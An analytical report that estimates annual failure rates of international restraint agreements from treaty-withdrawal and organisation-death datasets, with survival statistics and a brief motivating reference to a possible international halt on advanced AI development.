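# Estimating annual failure rates of international restraint agreements from the historical record

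## Annual failure rates and what it means for an agreement to fail

A restraint agreement is an international agreement under which states forgo or limit a weapon, a technology or an activity. The term also covers any body that runs the agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars most of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. The whaling convention of 1946 restricts an industry.

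Some restraint agreements hold for generations. Others expire, lose an essential member, or stay in force on paper while a party secretly breaks them. An annual failure rate summarizes this record as the probability that an agreement still standing at the start of a year fails during that year. Analysts can use the rate to compare a five-year-old agreement with a fifty-year-old one, and can apply it to agreements that do not exist yet, such as a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. Such a halt might have to hold for decades, and over that time a risk of a few per cent a year accumulates into a large one.

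Before anyone can calculate the figure, they have to decide when an agreement starts to count and which event counts as its failure.

### Joining, leaving and expiring

Most of the law comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how treaties work. A state usually begins by signing, but if the treaty also requires ratification, the signature does not yet bind the state to the treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes such a signature as an expression of willingness to continue, which brings with it a duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state later accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, and the gap between the two steps gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the laws they need. A state can also join a treaty that others have already negotiated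 and signed through accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty enters into force on the date or condition set in its text. For a treaty among many states, the condition is commonly that a fixed number of states consent, and sometimes that particular states do.

It is sensible to count an agreement's age from its entry into force, because until then states have little obligation to break. But this leaves out agreements that have been adopted but are not in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, cannot enter into force until certain named states join, and *Terminating Treaties*, by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, still listed it as not in force in 2012. Counting from entry into force gives the treaty no years at risk and no failure, whereas counting from adoption gives it sixteen years by 2012 and requires a decision about whether that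 wait amounts to a failure.

Many treaties contain a withdrawal clause, which lets a state leave lawfully. Helfer cites a random sample of 142 agreements in which 60% had one, though more than half of the security agreements did not. The clause usually requires six or twelve months' notice but no reasons. Arms control treaties are stricter in form. Under the ABM Treaty, a party could leave if it judged for itself that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it had to say what those events were. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention's default rule bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then the state must give twelve months' notice. Humphrey Waldock, who worked on the rule for the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, wanted to treat disarmament treaties as permanent, but the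 drafters disagreed over his list of treaty types and settled for the vaguer wording.

A state that gives notice of withdrawal stays bound until the notice period ends, and it can retract the notice before then. An analyst who dates withdrawals by their announcement will therefore place many of them six months or a year earlier than one who dates them by when they take legal effect, and will count some that never happen.

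Expiry dates are common too. Helfer cites another random sample, of 146 treaties, in which two-thirds had a finite duration. New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010 on strategic nuclear arms, had a term of ten years and allowed an extension of up to five. The NPT began with a term of twenty-five years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. So an expiry date may mark the end of an agreement, or only the point at which its parties decide whether to continue it.

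### What counts as failure

An exit is a state's formal withdrawal from an agreement that continues for the others. An ending is the point at which an agreement stops binding anyone. A violation is a breach by a state that remains a party.

Withdrawal by one state ends a two-party treaty but usually not a larger one. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end when its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless its text provides for that. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002, and the convention stayed in force throughout. The effect of a withdrawal also depends on which state leaves. Sometimes the law makes a state essential. Helfer quotes a commentator's view that the test-ban treaty, once in force, would terminate if one of its required members withdrew. More often, a state is essential in practice. A ban on a weapon that only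 two states can build restrains very little once one of them leaves, however many other parties remain.

Violations are harder to classify. The United Nations convention on the law of treaties defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the law does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Such a breach gives the other parties grounds to suspend or terminate the treaty. But it does not end the treaty by itself, and the other parties cannot act on a breach they do not know about, so a treaty can stay in force for years after it has stopped restraining the state that matters most. A treaty can also collapse openly, when parties visibly stop complying without withdrawing.

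It can also be hard to distinguish exit from violation. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General rejected the attempt, and in 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the treaty. The episode would appear in a list of announced withdrawals but not in a list of effective ones. On Helfer's account of the law, if North Korea had simply stopped carrying out the treaty, it would have remained a party, possibly one in breach.

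Some agreements end without a dispute. A treaty may run its full term as its parties agreed, but the restraint still ends if nothing follows it. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty also ends when all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject and either intend the later one to govern or cannot apply both at once. Helfer points out that replacing an old treaty with its revision can update states' obligations without lowering their overall commitment. Counting every replacement as a failure will therefore overstate the risk, although a successor with looser limits might deserve to count. Disuse, which lawyers call desuetude, is the hardest ending to date because no document records it.

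These dates can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose twelve states sign a treaty banning an orbital weapon that only two of them, A and B, can build. It enters into force on 1 January 2002 with a term of twenty-five years, and every later event also falls on a 1 January. B begins secret work on the weapon in 2006. C, which has no space programme, withdraws in 2010. A's intelligence services expose B in 2015, and A withdraws in 2017. B tests the weapon openly in 2019 but never formally leaves the treaty. The parties abandon their meetings and inspections in 2021. Nine of the ten remaining parties bring a looser successor into force in 2024. Because the tenth stays out, the old treaty does not legally end until its term runs out in 2027.

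| Definition of failure | Year | Age of the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden violation | 2006 | 4 |
| Exit of any state | 2010 | 8 |
| Exit of an essential state | 2017 | 15 |
| Open collapse | 2019 | 17 |
| Disuse | 2021 | 19 |
| Replacement by a successor | 2024 | 22 |
| Expiry | 2027 | 25 |

A failure rate is nearly useless without a definition of failure, because the definition determines the date. Someone worried about the weapon itself would date this agreement's failure to 2006, while a treaty lawyer would date it to 2027. An outsider who compiled a dataset in 2014 would have found no violation to record, although it had begun eight years earlier.

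### From failures to a yearly rate

Statisticians call the yearly failure rate a hazard rate. *Event History Methods* (Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey 2010), a guide for social scientists, gives it as h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where S(t) is the probability that an agreement has not failed by age t and f(t) is the density of failures at that age. Dividing by S(t) limits the rate to agreements that have not yet failed. If 100 agreements begin together, and ten fail in the first year and nine in the second, the hazard rate is 10% in both years, because only 90 agreements remained at the start of the second.

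The basic estimate needs nothing more than counting and a division:

hazard rate = number of failures ÷ agreement-years of exposure

An agreement-year is one agreement in force for one year, so ten agreements that each lasted twelve years make 120 agreement-years. For the invented weapons treaty alone, the failure rate is one in 4 agreement-years, or 25% a year, if the hidden violation counts as the failure, and one in 25, or 4% a year, if expiry does.

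Exits need a different denominator, because a treaty with many members can lose several and continue. The natural unit is the party-year, which is one state bound by one agreement for one year and corresponds to the person-year in medical statistics. In an example from the software company StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval*, 200 people observed for one year and 100 observed for two make 400 person-years, and 14 events among them make a rate of 3.5%. In the weapons treaty, C contributes 8 party-years, A contributes 15 and the other ten states contribute 25 each, for a total of 273. Two exits in 273 party-years is a rate of 0.7% a year. This rate, which looks reassuring beside the other figures, is the risk for one state. If each of the twelve members independently ran that risk, the chance that at least one would leave in a given year would be about 8%.

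Once there is a rate, survival follows from it. In the notation of NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, an engineering handbook from the US standards institute, the probability of failure by age t is 1 − exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up over all the years to t. If the hazard is the same every year, H(t) is simply ht, and so

S(t) = exp(−ht)

The half-life, the age by which half of such agreements have failed, comes from setting S(t) to one half: it is ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 divided by the rate. (Strictly, h in this formula is a continuous rate, and the chance of failure within one full year is 1 − exp(−h). At h = 0.05 that is 4.9%, so for rates of a few per cent the difference hardly matters. At 0.25 it is 22%.)

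| Hazard rate per year | Half-life | Survival to 10 years | Survival to 30 years | Survival to 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 95% | 86% | 78% |
| 1% | 69 years | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 2% | 35 years | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| 5% | 14 years | 61% | 22% | 8% |

An agreement with a 1% annual failure rate will probably last fifty years, while one with a 2% rate probably will not. Over ten years the difference is modest, so a long AI halt would need a more precise estimate of the rate than a short one.

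The formula assumes a constant hazard, though the real one may rise or fall as an agreement ages. It also implies that an agreement's chance of surviving approaches zero over time. Williford (2021), in *Using the Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, objects that standard survival models in political science assume every case will eventually fail, when many never do. His example is that most countries that have had a civil war will not have another. A ban on a weapon that nobody wants any more may also never fail. Pooling such a ban with fragile agreements produces an average failure rate that is too high for the ban and too low for the fragile agreements.

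### Agreements that have not failed yet

Many agreements in any dataset are still in force when someone compiles it, so only their minimum lifespans are known. This is called censoring, and Box-Steffensmeier and Sokhey illustrate it with a military dispute that is still going on when the study ends. Dropping such cases and averaging only the completed lifespans gives badly wrong answers.

In an invented set of eight agreements, three failed, at ages 4, 6 and 10, and five are still in force, at ages 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The three that failed lasted 20 years in total, an average of 6.7, so counting them alone gives a rate of 3/20, or 15% a year, and a half-life of less than five years. But the five survivors add another 100 agreement-years without a failure, so the proper estimate is 3/120, or 2.5% a year, with a half-life of about 28 years. Leaving out the survivors makes the estimated rate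 six times too high. Treating their present ages as final lifespans is a smaller error in the same direction, since it counts eight failures instead of three and gives 6.7% a year.

Dividing failures by total exposure gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of a constant hazard h. An agreement that fails at age t contributes h·exp(−ht) to the likelihood, which measures how well a given h accounts for the whole dataset. An agreement still in force at age t contributes exp(−ht), its probability of lasting that long. For d failures and T agreement-years in total, the product of these contributions is h^d · exp(−hT), which is largest when h = d/T. NIST gives the same estimate in inverted form, as total time divided by total failures, and notes that it holds whether or not the data contain censored cases.

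Censoring also helps when agreements can fail in several ways. An analyst interested only in withdrawals can treat an agreement that was replaced by a successor in its twelfth year as twelve years of exposure with no failure. NIST recommends this method for products that can break in more than one way, provided the ways are independent. Treaties do not always meet that condition. States may negotiate a successor because a member is threatening to leave, in which case the replacement hides an exit that was about to happen and the estimated withdrawal rate is too low. Secret violations are also hard to date, because investigators may know only that the cheating began between two dates. NIST calls this interval data, and a careful estimate uses the whole interval rather than assuming a particular year.

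### How much a handful of failures can tell

Three failures in 120 agreement-years might easily have been one or six. The standard way to express this uncertainty uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a constant rate. McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* sets out the exact method. The lower limit is the expected count at which the chance of seeing at least as many failures as occurred is 2.5%. The upper limit is the expected count at which the chance of seeing that many or fewer is 2.5%. Both can be calculated from the chi-square distribution. For d failures, the lower limit is half the distribution's 2.5% point with 2d degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half its 97.5% point with 2d + 2 degrees of freedom.

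For three observed failures, the 95% limits on the expected number of failures are 0.62 and 8.77. Dividing by 120 agreement-years gives annual failure rates of 0.5% and 7.3%, which correspond to half-lives of about 134 and 9.5 years. The data are therefore consistent with anything from an agreement that will probably outlast everyone who negotiated it to one that will probably fail within a decade.

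Adding agreements to the sample narrows the interval only if it also adds failures. According to NIST, the width of such intervals shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of failures, so a test in which five of ten items fail is more informative than one in which two of a thousand do. Thirty failures in 1,200 agreement-years, which is more data than the history of arms control provides, would give the same 2.5% estimate with an interval of 1.7% to 3.6%.

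McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* shows that the exact 95% interval is, if anything, slightly too wide, because it captures the true value more than 95% of the time. That guarantee depends on the failures being independent. Several nuclear treaties have had the same two principal parties, and one breakdown in relations between them could end more than one treaty. Counting such linked failures as separate events makes the interval too narrow.

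When there are no failures, the estimate d/T is zero, which is not credible, but the exact method still gives an upper limit. If the expected count is μ, the Poisson probability of seeing no failures is exp(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is very nearly 3. The upper 95% bound on the rate is therefore about 3 divided by the exposure. Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no deaths or complications. For n patients, with n above 30, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. This bound is one-sided. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval is about 3.69 divided by the exposure.

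The rule is a useful check on arguments from a single durable treaty. The NPT had been in force for twenty-five years without ending when its parties extended it in 1995. Zero endings in 25 agreement-years gives an upper bound of 12% on the annual failure rate, which corresponds to a half-life of less than six years. That bound is too low if someone chose the treaty because it had lasted.

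## How often states leave treaties, and when an exit ends the agreement

Formal exit is the easiest kind of failure to count, because the United Nations publishes the notices of withdrawal for treaties on its register. Scholars have used these notices to count exits across thousands of treaties, far more than there have been in arms control. But a treaty with many members usually survives an exit, so the risk that a state leaves is very different from the risk that the agreement ends.

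### What the main datasets count

In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals (also called denunciations) from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 on, there was about one withdrawal every ten days. But only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had lost any members this way.

In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Averell Schmidt used the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's public treaty registry, to count 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties, and 1,430 withdrawals, from 1945 to 2010. He classified 572 of the withdrawals as unilateral exits, in which one state leaves while others remain bound. Of those, 222 were initial exits, the first from a given treaty.

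Helfer's total is larger mainly because he counted nearly every denunciation that took effect under an exit clause. Some were what he calls "housekeeping", in which a foreign ministry reviews its old agreements and drops those that no longer matter. Others accompanied a new commitment. For instance, a state that ratifies the International Labour Organization's convention on the minimum age for work automatically leaves earlier agreements on the subject.

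Schmidt wanted the contentious cases, so he removed exits of this kind. He also removed treaties that the parties ended together, such as the Warsaw Pact in 1991, and exits that followed from a change in a state's legal position. For example, when Greece joined the European Economic Community in 1981, it left several economic agreements to which the Community already belonged. Schmidt had 1,430 exits before filtering and 572 after, while Helfer counted 1,547. The filter therefore accounts for 858 of the 975 exits that separate the two final counts. The other 117 probably come from differences in coverage. Helfer also searched the archives of the labour organization and the Council of Europe, although his count stops six years earlier than Schmidt's.

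For a restraint agreement, Schmidt's filter is the better starting point, because a state that swaps an old labour convention for its revision has not abandoned a restraint. But the filter also removes collective terminations, which can end a restraint. Neither scholar's method can detect a state that stops complying without sending a notice. Only two of Schmidt's 222 initial exits broke the treaty's own rules on notice. In one, Britain left a European agreement on visas for refugees in 2003 with four days' notice instead of the required three months. Schmidt suspects that the register misses many exits that break the rules.

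### From counts to annual rates

Schmidt's totals do not include how long each ratification lasted, so calculating an annual exit rate requires assuming an average. If ratifications were spread evenly over the 66 years he covers, they would have been at risk of exit for about 33 years on average. States ratified more treaties in the later decades, so the average is lower. A mean of 25 years is only a guess, though a reasonable one.

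Assuming a mean of 25 years per ratification, the 74,255 ratifications give 1,856,375 party-years. Dividing the 572 unilateral exits by that total gives a rate of 0.031% a year, or one exit in about 3,200 party-years. The rate would be 0.051% if the true mean were 15 years and 0.022% if it were 35 years.

The same exits can also be used to calculate a rate per treaty. If the 2,579 treaties were in force for an average of 25 years (again an assumption), the exposure is 64,475 agreement-years and the rate is 0.89% a year. This is 29 times the rate per ratification because the average treaty has about 29 ratifications. Counting only initial exits lowers the rate per treaty to 0.34% a year.

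| Event | Number | Assumed exposure | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any denunciation (Helfer) | 1,547 | 800,525 party-years | 0.19% | 0.18–0.20% |
| Any withdrawal (Schmidt) | 1,430 | 1,856,375 party-years | 0.077% | 0.073–0.081% |
| Unilateral exit (Schmidt) | 572 | 1,856,375 party-years | 0.031% | 0.028–0.033% |
| Unilateral exit (Schmidt) | 572 | 64,475 agreement-years | 0.89% | 0.82–0.96% |
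| Initial exit (Schmidt) | 222 | 64,475 agreement-years | 0.34% | 0.30–0.39% |
| Initial exit from a security treaty (Schmidt) | 9 | 6,100 agreement-years | 0.15% | 0.07–0.28% |

The intervals reflect only the Poisson uncertainty in the number of events and treat exits as independent, so they greatly understate the total uncertainty. Helfer's rate is six times Schmidt's for the same unit, partly because Helfer counted more events as exits and partly because he counted fewer than half as many ratifications. Schmidt's ratifications include accessions, acceptances, successions and other ways of becoming bound. More data of the same kind would not resolve these differences in counting.

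The last row comes closest to restraint agreements, but its rate of 0.15% a year is no guide to how long an arms control treaty will last. At that rate, it would take more than four centuries for half of all security treaties to lose a first member. Schmidt's security category covers 244 multilateral treaties of many kinds, few of which limit a weapon that a member badly wants. Both scholars also left out two-party treaties, including the main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, where one exit ends the agreement.

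### Which treaties states leave, and which states leave them

Bree Bang-Jensen's *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a 2022 doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, identified more than 4,800 withdrawals from publicly registered treaties between 1919 and 2019. States left economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security treaties. Schmidt's data fit this pattern, with initial exits from 3.7% of his security treaties and 8.6% of all his treaties.

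Bang-Jensen also trained software to label treaty texts for several legal features. Two of them, precision and delegation, significantly raised the likelihood of exit. Precision is how exactly the rules specify what states must do, and delegation is the transfer of authority to a third party such as a court. Strong obligation, especially procedures for settling disputes, may lower that likelihood.

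If this holds for restraint agreements, those that depend on inspection would be more likely to lose members, because inspectors need precise rules and delegated authority. But states may write detailed rules and create courts for the subjects where they expect trouble, in which case these features would accompany exits without causing them. By contrast, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) report in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* that states are no more likely to leave international organizations with greater authority or tougher enforcement.

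Bang-Jensen found that Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are not known for hostility to treaties, were among the states most prone to leave them, even relative to the number they had joined. Many of these departures may be the housekeeping that Helfer described, so a state's high exit rate is weak evidence of whether it would abandon an important agreement.

Few agreements on advanced weapons or technology could work without the United States, so its record deserves separate attention. *ExitUS Dataset*, a working paper by Tim Heinkelmann-Wild, records more than 160 cases between 1945 and 2024 in which the United States ended its support for an international agreement or organization, or about two a year. He found that these cases were not confined to recent years, to periods of American decline or to presidents who preferred to act alone. His data in the *Munich Security Report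 2025* indicate that levels of withdrawal during Donald Trump's first term were similar to those under earlier presidents, including Bill Clinton.

A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. *Good to know exiting an international organization*, a Good Authority explainer by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, counts 18 American withdrawals before 2026. It includes only formal intergovernmental organizations, which have a founding treaty, an independent secretariat and at least three member states. The United States never left more than two in a year, so its 18 exits fell in at least nine years. That is at least 8% of the years since 1914, compared with an average of 2% for all countries. Part of the gap is because the United States belongs to more organizations than most states.

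When a state leaves a treaty, the other members also become less likely to join agreements it belongs to. Schmidt compared states that shared a treaty with the departing state and similar states that did not, before and after each initial exit. Over the next seven years, the treaty's members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements to which the departing state already belonged. He puts this at 29 missing ratifications out of 368 for an average treaty, which is a mild deterrent for a government that thinks its security is at stake.

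### The exits of 2025 and 2026

All these datasets end before a run of exits that included several from disarmament treaties. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, a step that Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) calls unprecedented. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania notified the UN on 27 June that they were leaving the 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines. Their exits took effect on 27 December, after the required six months. The mine-clearance charity MAG expected Finland's exit to take effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) describes the five departures as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

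The landmine ban treaty had 165 parties and had been in force since 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. If all 165 had belonged from the start, they would have accumulated 4,455 party-years by the end of 2025, and five exits in that time would give a rate of 0.11% a year. The true rate is somewhat higher because many states joined later, but even 0.11% is more than three times the average from Schmidt's data.

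But the five exits were hardly separate events. Semafor's *Poland and Baltic nations to quit landmine treaty over Russia threat* (2025) reports that Poland and the three Baltic states announced their plans in a joint statement, which cited the growing military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus. Counting the five exits as one decision gives a rate of 0.02%. Neither figure shows that the treaty, which still binds about 160 states, has lost the five for which landmines had the most immediate military use.

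The American departures raise a different counting problem. On 7 January 2026, President Trump announced in a memorandum that the United States would withdraw from 66 international bodies. Good Authority counts only six of them as formal intergovernmental organizations, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and a study group on lead and zinc. Most of the other bodies outside the UN lack a secretariat, state members or regular meetings. Some of the UN bodies on the list, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States cannot formally leave them.

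Six exits would still be three times the previous American maximum for a year, and would affect about 7% of the roughly 90 formal organizations to which the United States belongs. Some may never happen, since von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that states carry out only about 10% of their threats to withdraw, and governments have also retracted formal notices during the waiting period. The United States announced its exit from UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, in 2025, but the exit takes effect only on 31 December 2026. It has left UNESCO twice before and returned both times. About half of all states that withdraw from an organization eventually rejoin it.

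Despite these cases, the two scholars see no rising trend. They count 387 withdrawals from international organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, while the number of organizations grew. Withdrawals peaked during periods of geopolitical upheaval. The Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization in 1935–1940, and the Soviet bloc left several global organizations in 1949–1952.

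### When an exit ends the agreement

An organization can lose members for decades and survive. The International Monetary Fund was barely affected when Poland, Cuba and Indonesia left during the Cold War, but the League of Nations fell from 58 members to 23 before it dissolved in 1946. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) tracks 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014 to find out which pattern is typical. The study counts an organization as dead if it has fewer than three members, holds no plenary meeting for ten years or dissolves its secretariat, unless a successor replaces it.

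The study used a Cox model, a standard method in survival analysis. The model compares organizations of the same age and estimates the factor by which an exit in the previous year multiplies the hazard rate. It adjusts for each organization's size, region and purpose, and for the world wars.

An exit by any member multiplies an organization's risk of death by an estimated 1.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 6.4. This is weaker evidence than the paper suggests for its view that an ordinary exit does not endanger an organization, because the data are also consistent with an exit multiplying the risk several times over. Deaths are rare, at 0.7% of organization-years, and few of them closely followed an exit.

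Only the exit of a founding member clearly signals that an agreement is more likely to end. The hazard rate is about 5 times higher after such an exit, with an interval from 1.4 to 20. Even this estimate probably rests on very few deaths. The dataset contains 74 exits by founders, and at the average death rate only about half a death would be expected in the years that followed them, so a fivefold increase implies two or three. According to the paper, a founder's exit may also be a symptom of an agreement's decline. Founding states left the Warsaw Pact before it dissolved, but the end of the Cold War caused both the exits and the dissolution.

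Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's findings on several exits at once changed between versions. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, used data from 1815 to 2014 and found that an organization's risk of death was about three times higher when a third of its members left. The published version finds no significant effect. It measures exits in the year before a death, and it omits two small organizations for which exit and death were practically the same event. One of them was the Central Treaty Organization, a military alliance that Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left in 1979, the year it died.

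Omitting such cases makes sense for a study of whether exits cause large organizations to decline, but it removes the evidence most relevant to restraint agreements. This is because an agreement among a few capable states resembles the Central Treaty Organization more than the International Monetary Fund.

The draft's most surprising result was that an organization's risk of death appeared to fall by about 100% when a regional hegemon left. Regional hegemons are the dominant states of their regions, such as Brazil in South America or the United States in North America. The draft suggests that a powerful state's departure can push the remaining members to reform the organization or unite behind it. One of its examples is the UN's industrial development organization, which lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in the 1990s but cut staff, restructured and survived.

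The statistical evidence for a protective effect is very thin, though. Regional hegemons left in only 39 organization-years, and no affected organization died in the same year. At a death rate of 0.7%, the expected number of deaths was 0.27, so there was a 76% chance of seeing none even if these exits had no effect. The published version uses economically powerful members instead of regional hegemons. Its estimate is similarly extreme and is based on about 100 exits, for which the chance of seeing no deaths would be about 50% by the same calculation.

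An organization's survival also doesn't show that its restraint still works. Japan left the whaling commission over its ban on commercial whaling. The commission survived, and may even have become more united, but the ban no longer bound Japan. Where an agreement depends on control of a supply, losing one major producer can end it. Australia, which mined about 30% of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association, and the association dissolved a few years later.

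Exits are also a poor guide to endings. Only 7% of the organizations that died in the published study had a recorded exit at any earlier date, so an estimate built from exits alone would miss most endings.

### From one party's risk to the agreement's risk

Some agreements fail as soon as one capable party leaves. A halt on a technology that any of ten states could develop alone is an example, since one departure would put pressure on the other nine to follow. Suppose there are n such parties, and each has a probability p of leaving or openly breaking the agreement in a given year. Each stays with probability 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, all of them stay with probability (1 − p)^n, and the agreement's hazard rate is

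1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 10 parties has an independent 0.5% chance of leaving each year (p = 0.5%, n = 10), and any exit ends the agreement, the agreement's chance of ending is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9% a year. A single party with that risk has an even chance of remaining for about 138 years, but the agreement has an even chance of lasting only about 14 years and a 22% chance of lasting thirty.

| Annual risk per party | 2 capable parties | 10 capable parties | 30 capable parties |
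|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 14% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 18% | 45% |

The top row uses roughly the average rate from Schmidt's data, and the other two rows are illustrative. For small risks the result is close to n × p, so a percentage error in either input produces about the same percentage error in the result. The average over all treaties and all states is probably much too low for p here, because a state that can build what the treaty forbids has more reason to leave than one that cannot.

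The formula also depends on states deciding independently whether to leave, and Schmidt's data allow a rough check. With about 29 parties per treaty and an annual risk of 0.031% each, independent decisions would produce a first exit in 0.88% of agreement-years. The observed figure is 0.34%, so exits cluster. A treaty that lost any member unilaterally lost 2.6 on average. This may partly be because a few treaties turned out badly for many of their members, as Helfer suspected. The rest would come from shared shocks and imitation, which affect the calculation differently.

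A shared shock is an event that makes several states want to leave at once, as Russia's war in Ukraine did for the landmine treaty. If p stays the same on average, shared shocks make the agreement safer than the formula implies, because the exits are concentrated in fewer years. In the extreme case where all ten parties always act together, the hazard rate is 0.5% instead of 4.9%.

Suppose, less extremely, that one year in fifty is a crisis in which each party has a 15% chance of leaving, and that the chance is 0.2% in other years. Each party's average annual chance of leaving is still about 0.5%, but the probability that at least one party leaves in a given year falls to 3.5%. The probability that three or more leave together rises more than 200-fold, from 0.0015% to 0.36%. Clustering is therefore dangerous mainly for agreements that could survive one departure but not several. Clustering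 also makes p hard to estimate, because someone who had seen only ordinary years would estimate it at 0.2%.

After one state leaves an agreement, others may imitate it. When Britain left the UN's industrial development organization in 2012, eight more states followed by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas consider such cascades unusual, and think they are more likely when the first state to leave is powerful. If one exit is enough to end an agreement, later exits don't affect when it fails, and counting them inflates the estimate. The estimate should then use the rate of initial exits per party-year, which is 0.012% rather than 0.031% on Schmidt's figures and the same assumed exposure. States can also copy an exit from a different agreement, or leave early because they expect others to leave, and this kind of imitation raises the risk of the first exit too.

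## How often international organisations, alliances and US agreements end

Scholars have also directly counted the endings of international organizations, military alliances and US agreements, including the many that happened without any party withdrawing first. Most of these are not restraint agreements, but they far outnumber arms control treaties, and many more of them have ended.

### How organizations die

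*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) reports that 216 of the 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2006 no longer existed in 2016. An earlier version of her dataset, with foundings up to 2005 and deaths up to 2015, includes 218 deaths (39%) and more detail on how they happened.

The count includes only organizations with at least three member states and a secretariat or headquarters, as in the studies of withdrawal, so it excludes every two-party arms control commission. It also excludes bodies that other organizations created.

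Under her rules, an organization can end in five ways. Members dissolved 58 organizations, including the Warsaw Pact in 1991. Successors replaced 61, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. Another 40 merged into other bodies, 48 fell into disuse, and four expired with their founding treaties, including the European Coal and Steel Community in 2002. These figures add up to 211, which leaves seven organizations with no published cause of termination.

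Two of the rules for counting deaths affect the rate. A change of name or headquarters does not count as a death, and a succession counts only if the membership, mandate or functions changed significantly. An organization counts as dead from disuse only after ten years without activity, so one that last met in 2008 would still have been counted as alive in the 2015 data. This makes the most recent death rates too low.

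Successions and mergers make up almost half of the endings with a known cause. Counting only dissolution, disuse and expiry leaves 110 endings. This narrower count is probably more relevant to restraint agreements, provided that any successor agreement keeps the old limits.

The choice also affects which organizations look fragile. Security organizations, which include alliances and disarmament bodies, were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones such as standard-setters. They had the highest hazard rate of any type, but their difference from economic organizations is statistically significant only when successions count as survival. She argues that upheaval can remove a security organization's whole purpose, leaving states no reason to replace the organization. States more often replace a technical body because they still need its work but cannot reform it.

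Organizations with many members died less often, as did those open to all states. This may partly be because successful organizations attract members. After adjustment for other features, European organizations had about seven times the hazard rate of global ones, and African and American organizations about six times. The unadjusted gap is much smaller, as 41% of regional organizations have died, compared with 28% of global ones.

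She suggests that a global organization survives a regional crisis because members elsewhere still want its services. A weapons treaty is less protected in this way, because members far from the crisis cannot make up for the loss of a state that can build the weapon.

### Endings cluster around upheaval

International organisations tend to end in waves. States founded 48 organisations between 1815 and 1914, and only one of them ended in that period, so a failure rate estimated in early 1914 would have been close to zero. Of the 47 that existed that year, 16 had ended by 1929, a rate of about 2.7% a year.

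For each decade, she reports the share of existing organizations that died. If that share is d, a constant yearly death rate of 1 − (1 − d)^(1/10) would produce it.

| Decade | Share that died | Rate per year | Survival to 30 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 19% | 2.1% | 53% |
| 1930s | 25% | 2.8% | 42% |
| 1940s | 29% | 3.4% | 36% |
| 1980s | 5% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 1990s | 18% | 2.0% | 55% |

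These rates are slightly too low if the shares include organizations founded partway through a decade, which were not at risk for all ten years. The rates also depend on where the decade boundaries fall. When she moved them, the rate at which organizations ended appeared higher around the First World War and lower around the end of the Cold War.

The waves of endings were stronger within individual regions. In Europe, 78% of regional organizations ended in the 1930s, or about 14% a year. In Africa, the peak came in the 1950s and 1960s, during decolonization. The percentages for single regions are based on small numbers of organizations, but the timing is consistent with each region's political history.

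Sometimes a single decision ended several organizations. In November 1936 Germany withdrew from the international commissions that managed the Rhine, Danube, Elbe and Oder rivers. The Rhine commission still operates. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, the other three never met again, although nobody formally dissolved them.

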